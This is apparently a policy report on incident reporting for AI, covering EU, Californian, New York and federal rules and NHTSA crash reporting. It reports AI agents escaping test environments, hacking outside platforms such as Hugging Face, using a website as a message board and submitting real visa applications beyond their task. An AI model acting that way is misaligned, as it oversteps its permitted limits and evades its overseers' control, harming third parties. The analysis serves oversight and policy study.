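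2. The provider files with the Spanish market surveillance authority. If the same thing happened in France, it files there too.
3. The provider investigates, assesses the risk and corrects the fault. Before changing the software in a way that could hide the cause, it must inform the authorities.
4. The Spanish authority informs the national bodies that protect fundamental rights. Within seven days of receiving the report, it takes whatever measures it considers appropriate.
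5. The authority immediately notifies the Commission, whether or not it has acted.

This sequence leaves out competitors whose software has the same flaw. They might hear of a public measure, such as a recall, or read about the case in the press, but nobody has to tell them what went wrong.

A report under Article 55 takes a shorter path, from the developer to the AI Office and perhaps to national authorities. The last paragraph of *Article 55* makes the information subject to the confidentiality rules in Article 78. Those rules allow authorities to issue warnings, so the AI Office could send other developers an anonymised account of an escape from a test environment. But neither reporting article requires it to do so, or to publish even the number of reports it receives.

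Outsiders have learned of recent incidents from sources other than serious incident reports. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* lists independent research, as well as disclosures by AI companies, breached companies and government evaluators. GovAI, the research organisation that published the paper, also proposes reforms.

### Did the law require a report on Hugging Face?

OpenAI notified the EU, but that does not establish that it was required to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The text of the Act supports the second claim better than the first.

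Nobody died in the breach, and there is no public sign that it irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, so the remaining grounds for a serious incident report are fundamental rights and property. The agents obtained credentials belonging to Hugging Face users, and exposing personal data can violate EU data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. But a modest number of credentials might not be enough if the AI Office borrowed the large-scale test from its guidance on high-risk systems. The property argument requires treating compromised servers, or the cost of cleaning them up, as serious harm to property. Both arguments are reasonable, but either could fail.

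The Code of Practice fits the case much better because it explicitly lists cyberattacks. But the code is voluntary and cannot broaden the Act's definition of a serious incident, so a developer that has not signed it could argue that the same breach did not qualify.

The Act also exempts models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers argue this puts testing beyond the Act's reach. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials outside the laboratory, which do not include unintended escapes.

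The exemption, however, applies only before a model reaches the market, so it does not apply to tests of a model that customers already use. Internal use can also count as reaching the market, as when a developer builds a model into its own product or service. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for purely internal processes, but it does not extend to models with systemic risk. A developer whose staff use an unreleased model for their daily work may therefore already be covered by the rules. The rules are harder to apply to a new model that has only run in tests, even though developers test such models because they do not yet know what they can do.

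Suppose such a model breaks out of its test, enters another company's server, finds only public files and stops. Other developers could learn as much from this containment failure as from the one at Hugging Face. But this near miss would not be reportable, because none of the four harms has occurred, and the model may be exempt anyway. Whether the next escape is reportable could depend on what is on the server.

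### What the AI Office has received

Events at OpenAI suggest that this gap already affects coverage. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed in September 2026 that OpenAI had filed no formal report about RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent researchers had disclosed that OpenAI agents targeted the registry in May, in part by trying to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI responded that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit. OpenAI also had not reported the case in which its agents used a German-language website as a message board.

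OpenAI reported one of these three incidents. This doesn't show what share of reportable incidents get reported, because the other two may have fallen below the legal threshold and nobody knows how many more there were. But the one it reported appears to be the most serious, and Euractiv infers that the company may be interpreting its duty to report narrowly. The vague definition of a serious incident makes a narrow interpretation easy to defend. It also lets the company that would suffer from a report decide first whether an incident qualifies.

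The AI Office can formally request more information from providers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first such requests to 24 August, three weeks after the office's enforcement powers began. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's account of the report, both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that requests had been sent but did not name the recipients. The requests covered outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use models, and security, including whether developers test models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

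In November, the Commission asked both companies for more information about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to a news report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The reporting duty had probably not given the Commission a reliable count four months after the breach, though the Commission may have been checking figures it already had.

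Requests for information help against capture because they do not depend on a company's view of what is serious, but the company still supplies the answers. GovAI notes that the EU does not require an independent outside investigation after an incident. In an open letter to EU leaders, also summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups object that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and call for the capacity to verify them.

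### Speed, and the value of 27 authorities

The duty probably did little to help other developers learn sooner in the Hugging Face case. The Code's five-day limit would have run from the day OpenAI connected its models with the breach, not from the earlier warnings, and would have expired four days after the company's public disclosure. Anthropic published its findings only a day after the same limit, if it applied, would have expired. Other developers would not have learned of either case sooner from a confidential report unless someone had passed it on.

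An official channel could help more with incidents that companies do not publish. More than three months passed between the activity at RubyGems in May and the researchers' disclosure in September. Other developers could have learned of the problem much sooner if OpenAI had recognised it and reported it promptly, and the AI Office had then sent out an anonymised warning.

The AI Office is also a single point of failure for general-purpose models. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). They do not necessarily handle incident reports, but any close technical examination of a reported failure would presumably take time from their other work.

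Providers of high-risk systems report instead to authorities in 27 countries, according to where the incident occurred. Spreading reports across so many countries adds less resilience than it might seem to, because the authorities do not back one another up. If the Spanish authority lacks staff, the French one continues to work but does not take over the Spanish cases.

Having separate national authorities need not fragment the data, since each must send every serious incident to the Commission. If they all do so in a common format, the Commission will have a complete set of what providers report and could notice, for example, that five countries have each received one report about the same fault. But this depends on the authorities agreeing on what is serious, and the draft guidance meant to help them may miss some patterns. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent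 AI Incidents* objects that the draft assumes one system, one event and one clear cause, whereas some serious harms build up through repeated interactions between systems.

Overlapping laws may divide the data more than national borders do. If an AI system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, Article 73 requires a report only for breaches of fundamental rights. A misdiagnosis that kills a patient is reported under medical device law instead. This spares companies from filing the same report twice, but it leaves some of the most serious failures out of the AI Act's records. Someone would have to combine both sets of records to see whether a hospital's AI system and an insurer's had failed in the same way.

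### How many governments have a working channel

The EU is still ahead of most governments. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), assessed 24 countries using public information up to 31 August 2026. At most seven (fewer than 30%) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Gaps were also particularly evident in reviewing incidents afterwards and exchanging risk information across borders.

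More than seven countries could have an official channel of some kind, because a law that nobody has yet used may not count as a stable arrangement. The assessment relies on public information, so it could also underrate a government that receives reports in confidence and publishes nothing about them. Other developers would learn little from such a channel, even if the government used it well.

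## The United States: reports to California, New York and federal bodies

In the United States, states run the compulsory channels for reporting AI incidents. California passed its reporting law in 2025, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Federal agencies did not start building a channel until October 2026, and it is voluntary.

### What California requires

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The threshold is meant to spare smaller companies behind the frontier. These developers must report any "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

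- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that make it work), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

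A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

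The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that prepares for disasters. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model.

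Members of the public can report through the same mechanism. The office must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. Members of the public also have to explain why an event qualifies as a critical safety incident, so the mechanism lets more people report without widening the definition.

Reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office or the Attorney General may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering trade secrets and security. Other developers are not on that list, so they can expect to learn about incidents only from an annual summary, which the office must anonymise and aggregate before sending it to the Legislature and the Governor. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first summary.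 If the office reviewed an incident a few days after that date, it would not have to include it in a summary for almost a year, and aggregation might remove the details another developer would need.

A large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek. "Large" means annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of the company's revenue, compared with 3% in the EU. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

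SB 53 also provides two sources of information that don't depend on an incident. Large developers must regularly send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, by default every three months. The law also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. It doesn't protect reports to outside evaluators, so it would probably not have covered what OpenAI's dismissed researcher told METR.

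### Why the Hugging Face breach did not count

California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the wording of SB 53, the provisions on stolen weights and loss of control did not apply because nobody was injured. The agents' behaviour matched two of the law's three routes to catastrophe, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful oversight and evaded OpenAI's control, but the harm was far below the law's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

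Only the provision on deception leaves much room for argument. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack, so the exclusion for tests designed to provoke deception might not apply. But someone would still have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI, rather than merely got past its controls, and that this revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The company, which is the first to decide whether the provision applies, could reasonably conclude that either condition was not met.

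The breach was not unusual. In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) referred to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. But *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold in California, or the almost identical ones in New York and Illinois. The mandatory system may therefore cover almost none of these failures.

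A law aimed at catastrophes should produce few reports in a normal year, so a low count alone does not mean that the law has failed. But California also wants evidence about emerging risks, and a threshold of mass casualties excludes almost all of it. If major harm is as rare among AI incidents as in the hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, a system that accepts only reports of major harm misses more than 99% of the incidents regulators could learn from.

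Several of those involved now want a broader law. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that the governor should have accepted his original draft, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 a month after disclosing its part in the breach (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It had previously opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request may still be right, but a company that has already disclosed its worst incident loses little from a broader duty that would also fall on its competitors.

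In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules that revived parts of the vetoed bill, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations, published in November, include expanded incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and letting the state order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency. The threshold in SB 53 will stay the same unless the Legislature changes it.

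### New York's shorter clock

New York's legislature repealed the first version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) and replaced it with one much closer to California's law. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as California's, and the same figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion.

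Reports will go to a new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT) in New York's Department of Financial Services. Every three months, large developers will also send it summaries of the risks from internal use, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death, injury or catastrophe, plus one kind of dangerous deception | Essentially the same |
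| Clock | 15 days from discovering the incident | 72 hours from determining that it happened, or from learning enough to reasonably believe so |
| Imminent danger | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | The same |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services |
| Channel for the public | Yes | Yes |
| Public records law | Reports exempt | Reports exempt |
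| Publication | Annual anonymised summary of incidents | Annual reports on AI safety risks |
| Enforcement | Attorney General only | Attorney General; no private lawsuits |

The 72-hour limit was one of the most contentious points in the negotiations, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. When the period starts may matter as much as its length. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, the 72 hours begin once a company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so it cannot gain time by delaying its formal conclusion. California's wording, "discovering the critical safety incident", leaves a company more room to investigate before the reporting period starts.

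On 5 July 2026, OpenAI found that its agents had taken over an internal service. Under the definitions that California and New York adopted, this would not have triggered either state's reporting deadline, even if both laws had been in force. If the laws had also covered a model's escape from its test environment, New York's deadline would have expired on 8 July, three days before the models entered Hugging Face's systems, and California's on 20 July, nine days after. Even New York's deadline would have helped only if OpenAI's responders had recognised an escape and the state had then warned somebody.

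California and New York designed their laws to inform officials, not to warn other developers. According to the findings in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, reporting enables the government "to monitor effectively". According to California's findings, it also enables the government to assess and respond. What other developers receive depends on how much the annual reports contain.

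DIGIT can still fill in some of the details by issuing regulations and guidance. It can also charge the developers it covers fees to fund its work, which makes it less dependent on the state budget but means it will rely on the companies it supervises for income. It has had little time to prepare. In September, Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that the office had only just hired its first full-time employee.

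Registration for large developers opened on 10 November, and a week later the state's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. DIGIT does not appear to have published a draft rule on incident reports by then. Such a rule could explain what counts as a reasonable belief, or commit the office to sending anonymised warnings to registered developers. Adding near misses by rule would be harder, because the legislature wrote the definition of an incident into the statute.

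### Two copies of the same report

SB 53 covers any critical safety incident involving a developer's frontier models, wherever it happens, and New York's law uses the same wording. A developer would therefore report the same incident to both states, and California would still have the report if New York's DIGIT lost its staff. This makes the American arrangement more resilient than the European rules for high-risk systems, which divide incidents by territory.

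Duplicate reporting should add little work, because New York's form has the same four items as California's, according to IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports over a platform that financial regulators already use. The plan takes advantage of New York's decision to put DIGIT inside its financial regulator. It would inform states that have no reporting law, but the information would still circulate among officials rather than operators.

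Both copies are vulnerable because Congress can override state law. SB 53 explicitly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. A single federal statute could therefore close several state channels at once, whether or not it created a better one.

### A federal process without a federal duty

*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that no federal law requires AI developers in general to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models before it causes concrete harm. Some sectors have their own rules, such as the duty to report automated vehicle crashes. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and all 50 states require notice when certain personal data leaks. But a company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone. A bill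 in Congress would require reports of behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight.

The executive branch began to fill this gap in October 2026. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a disclosure by Anthropic prompted this. One of the company's models was supposed to complete a practice version of a government form. When the practice form failed to load, the model found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August.

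The White House's new task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that companies must report such incidents at once and promptly repair any damage. There is no clear federal duty to do so, so the pressure to comply is political, though it may still be considerable. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had recently signed a White House accord that commits them to controls and audits, and few of them would want to defy the White House over an incident.

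At its first formal meeting, the task force asked Emil Michael, an under secretary in the Department of War, to design a process for AI companies to notify federal officials of breaches, hacks and other incidents. A defence official can probably act quickly on a threat to national security, but has less obvious reason to share lessons with foreign developers or the small businesses that run the same agents.

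The next day three agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train and test advanced agents. They were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The practices define two kinds of event:

- A **control incident** occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the controls its operator set to limit the task or preserve human oversight. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected.
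- A **control near miss** is an event that fell short of this but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

Companies can share both kinds with the three agencies. The practices also call for companies to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, find the root cause, write a report afterwards and strengthen their controls before restarting the system.

These definitions cover most of what SB 53 misses. The visa applications and the Hugging Face breach both look like control incidents. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June and 5 July would probably also have qualified, before anyone outside the company suffered harm. However, companies are only required to follow SB 53's narrower definition, and using the broader ones is voluntary.

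The federal definition also has a gap, because it excludes events whose primary cause is an adversary's instruction, such as a command hidden in a web page. The case of the shop whose agent read such a command and emailed its customer list to a stranger would count as an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The distinction makes sense for analysis because the two failures need different fixes, but it is harder to apply in the first few days. Hugging Face, for example, could not tell at that stage whose agents had broken in or what anyone had told them to do.

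SB 53 could link the two systems. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for California's reporting rules if its requirements are at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chooses the substitute and fails to comply with it breaks California law, so California could in principle make a broad federal standard binding on developers that choose it. But guidance without firm deadlines would be unlikely to qualify as equivalent, and few developers would accept a wider duty unless it reduced their other paperwork.

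### When investigators read the reports

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The subpoenas reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The commission later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

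California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September and then subpoenaed the company, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reported that he sued in November, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the Hugging Face breach. California's reporting law did not require OpenAI to report the breach.

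As Hoefer explains, a candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Other developers need these details to avoid the same failure, but a prosecutor needs them too, to prove negligence. SB 53 does little to separate the two uses. Its exemption from the public records law keeps reports away from journalists and rivals, but does not stop the Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, from relying on them. The Act contains no safe harbour for a company that reports.

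It is hard to tell whether investigations have made AI companies less candid. Companies did not stop disclosing. Anthropic published the visa episode and several others on 9 October, over a week after the press had reported the FTC's investigation. But government bodies had received the visa applications and the false police tip, and might have traced them eventually. Such disclosures don't show what companies withhold when no outsider has evidence.

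The known delays have more than one cause. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected the false tip to the Philadelphia police only in late September and notified them in early October, so slow detection accounts for most of the delay. OpenAI discovered its agent's breach of the Australian Medicare portal about a month before it told the government, according to Fischer and Presta. It later conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. A company that worries about lawsuits has an extra reason to finish investigating first, but neither delay is clear evidence of that worry. Google's silence looks more like reluctance. It took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

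Enforcement probably has more effect on what companies write down about incidents that outsiders can't see than on whether they disclose visible ones. Similarly, some firms suppress findings after cyberattacks. Records of near misses would suffer most, because nobody outside the company knows to ask about them.

A narrow safe harbour could reduce this problem without giving careless companies immunity. Authorities could not use the report itself against the company, but they could still subpoena the underlying logs and emails. Kolt and colleagues suggest adding a financial incentive by having developers pay a sum in advance and get it back in instalments as long as they take part in good faith. Companies that withheld information could lose this money, although someone would have to judge good faith without knowing what a company had left out.

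### Near misses, cost and lawsuits

The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, wants a national incident database. Companies would have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, and could voluntarily report near misses and operational failures, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). Caroline Jeanmaire of the Future Society argues that companies could investigate root causes if they saw several similar incidents together, which no single company can do with its own records.

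Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, objects that sweeping reporting requirements would burden developers and collect information of little use. He would focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. He also warns that reporting could lead to lawsuits, and that the policy would be unlikely to succeed if it did. Jeanmaire replies that a well-designed system reduces the legal risk, because a company that took part and acted on the lessons can show that it behaved reasonably.

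That reply holds for a company that fixed the fault. If a company reported a near miss, did nothing and then had an accident, its report would be strong evidence against it. The company may deserve to lose in court, but it can foresee this when it decides whether to file. The objection about cost is weak for a form with four items and stronger for the full federal list of logs, analyses and follow-up reports. SB 53 already concentrates on critical incidents, and it has missed the breakouts.

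GovAI would go further than the Future Society by making near-miss reports compulsory. Its paper, by Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations, most of which SB 53 does not meet.

| GovAI's recommendation | SB 53 at present |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Only one kind of dangerous deception |
| Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | Included, but only above the same threshold |
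| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious events | No requirement |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its source | No requirement |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | No rule for evidence about incidents |
| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | None |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that they happen and share the lessons across the industry | Annual anonymised summary for the Legislature and Governor |

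The difference between the two proposals on near misses matters because voluntary reporting has a poor record in American hospitals. Mandatory reporting is difficult too, because a phrase like "could have caused harm" covers an enormous number of events at a company that tests hacking agents all day. A law could avoid this problem by naming specific events, such as a model reaching the internet from a test that was supposed to be sealed. The Hugging Face case clearly supports GovAI's recommendation on tracing agents, since four days passed between the public notice and the discovery of whose models were responsible.

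### Who checks, and who is left out

A broader duty would still rely on companies to describe their own failures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which shaped SB 53, called for a "trust but verify" ethos. In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published a guide to putting this into practice, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). The guide presents SB 53 as a way to avoid both the risk of entrenching bad rules by acting too early and the risk of leaving the public exposed by waiting. Under this approach, companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and government checks their claims. Officials then use what they learn to inform later laws.

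The argument depends on the government receiving useful evidence, and SB 53's threshold excludes much of it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues themselves write that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents and becomes better able to evaluate it. They also say that how incident information is sorted is one of the early choices that will shape the system for years. For incidents, SB 53 does more to trust developers than to verify what they send, because the Office of Emergency Services must review their reports but gets no specific power to investigate.

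People who understand frontier AI are scarce, and they move between the bodies involved. Since working on the guide, one contributor has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Such moves give the state expertise it badly needs, but the people who write, apply and comply with the rules may be former colleagues. Independent investigation of serious incidents would offer some protection against this kind of regulatory capture, if the investigators included people from outside this group.

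The Citizens and Technology Lab, a research group at Cornell University, is instead concerned that frontier developers are only part of the problem. The lab's main example, in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), is a University of Toronto experiment in which publicly available models, running on local machines, powered a computer worm that adapted its strategy as it spread. The developer of a downloadable model often cannot see what happens to it afterwards, so a reporting duty that falls only on developers will miss such incidents. Matias and Zhang would extend reporting along the whole supply chain and base it on how much autonomy a system has, where it is used and which tools it can operate, rather than on the computing power used to train it.

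They are right about the gap. The shop whose agent leaked its customer list has trained no model, so neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires it to report anything. SB 53 only encourages frontier developers to report incidents with their less powerful models. But Thierer's objection about cost is strongest here, because users have downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools and a small shop has no compliance department. Matias and Zhang propose infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, along with common standards for incident reports and for conflicts of interest. Without such measures, requiring everyone to report would probably produce a few careful reports from large companies and none from anyone else.

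## Automated driving: crash reports to one federal regulator

The United States has required reports for longer on one kind of AI, the software that drives cars. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, issued a Standing General Order that requires named companies to report crashes. FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes* counted 108 companies. Until then, NHTSA had relied largely on quarterly reports of deaths and injuries, which manufacturers filed only when someone alleged a defect. Those reports did not identify cars with automation.

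### Which crashes, and how soon

The order covers two kinds of system. A Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed while the driver keeps watching the road. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving, at least under some conditions. A crash involving either kind counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so crashes in which a driver takes over at the last moment are included.

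NHTSA has amended the order three times. The first amendment, in August 2021, only moved the forms to a website. The second and third changed the deadlines, and the third also narrowed the list of reportable crashes.

| Event | 2021 order | From May 2023 | From June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian or cyclist involved | 1 day, with an update at 10 days | The same | 5 days; pedestrians and cyclists only if struck |
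| Air bag deployment | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days for automated driving; no longer reportable by itself for Level 2 |
| Any other crash with automated driving | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly, if damage exceeds $1,000, or the car hit something or crashed alone |
| Nothing to report | Monthly confirmation | Monthly confirmation | No report |

The deadline runs from when the company has "notice", which NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines as information from any source, including news reports and lawsuits, whether or not the company has verified it. Companies that fail to report fully or truthfully face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

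NHTSA publishes the reports every month as a spreadsheet with the company, model, place, month, road conditions and a short account of the crash. The agency decided to keep the 2025 terms and said it planned to turn the order into a regulation in its May 2026 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities*. Without a regulation, the current order expires in April 2028.

### What the reports have taught

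NHTSA expects about 9,100 new crash reports a year, plus 445 updates. It assumes each takes two hours and estimates the labour cost at $2.4 million a year for some 110 companies. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car makers, objects that this estimate omits the work of examining crashes that turn out not to need reporting. Under older rules, manufacturers sent NHTSA about 18,000 claims and notices a year between 2018 and 2022. The objection is fair, but even ten times the official estimate would be only $24 million across the industry.

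NHTSA says that Level 2 reports have informed numerous investigations. Its 2026 speech *National AV Safety Forum* also mentions several recalls of automated vehicles but does not identify which of them began with a crash report.

Outsiders can learn a good deal from reading crash accounts. For most of a year, Tesla withheld the accounts of all its robotaxi crashes. It then released 17 of them, which Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* reproduced in May 2026. The count alone would have exaggerated the software's failures, because in eight of the crashes another road user ran into the Tesla, usually while the Tesla was standing still. In another eight, the Tesla hit something fixed or parked, and in the last it touched a dog that had run into the road.

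The accounts also revealed a problem that the count did not show. In two of the crashes, the car got stuck and an employee driving it remotely steered it into a fence or a barricade. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) reports a third such crash, which happened later in Houston, into a tree stump. Any company that lets staff drive its cars remotely could use this warning, but the public could not read what caused the first of these crashes, in July 2025, until about ten months later.

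### The missing miles

The main weakness of the data is that companies do not have to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. An invented example shows why this matters:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 40 | 10 |
| Miles driven | 20 million | 1 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 40 / 20 = 2 | 10 / 1 = 10 |

Company B crashes five times as often per mile as Company A, but NHTSA's spreadsheet would contain only the first row, which makes A look four times as dangerous. If B also learns of only half its crashes, its true rate is 20 per million miles. Even these rates would not show which software is safer if A drove mostly on motorways and B in city centres.

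Outsiders therefore have to estimate the miles. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026), a blog post about a Bloomberg analysis, divides an estimated 800,000 miles by 14 reported crashes to get one crash every 57,000 miles. Halving or doubling the mileage estimate would change that figure to about 29,000 or 114,000 miles.

NHTSA declined in May 2026 to start collecting mileage. It describes the order as an early warning of defects, not a basis for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and says it can ask for mileage when it investigates. Going without mileage is reasonable for some defects, since five cars driving into the same kind of barrier deserve attention however far the fleet has travelled. But if a company's crashes double after a software update, the agency cannot tell from the reports whether the increase came from the update or from a larger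 fleet.

Companies also publish their own safety rates. In a letter to NHTSA released by Senator Markey's office (2026), Senators Markey and Blumenthal object that Tesla has compared crashes that set off air bags in its own cars with a broader federal category, crashes in which a vehicle was towed. Tesla also counts a crash only if its system was on in the five seconds before it, not 30. Both choices make Tesla's system look safer, and the public cannot calculate a better figure from the federal data.

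### Crashes the manufacturer never hears about

Tesla files about 85% of all Level 2 reports, covering nearly 4,000 crashes, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026). Lambert acknowledges that Tesla's drivers probably use such systems for more miles than any other company's drivers. But manufacturers also differ in how much they know about crashes, and NHTSA warns in *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that a company whose cars transmit detailed crash data may report more crashes simply because it finds out about them.

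A carmaker can fail to detect fatal crashes involving its own driving system. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, cites a federal investigation of two such crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other when investigators contacted it after a month. Its cars transmitted data for evaluating the system, but Ford had not designed this data collection to include information about crashes.

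The order can therefore reward a manufacturer for not looking for crashes. Consumer Reports wants companies to be required to identify crashes wherever they have the technical means. NHTSA kept its definition, pointing out that notice can come from any source, not only the car. That covers a company that ignores a newspaper story about a crash, but not one that never learns of the crash or does not know that its system was on.

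### What Cruise left out

The hardest test of the order was a crash that Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, did report. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

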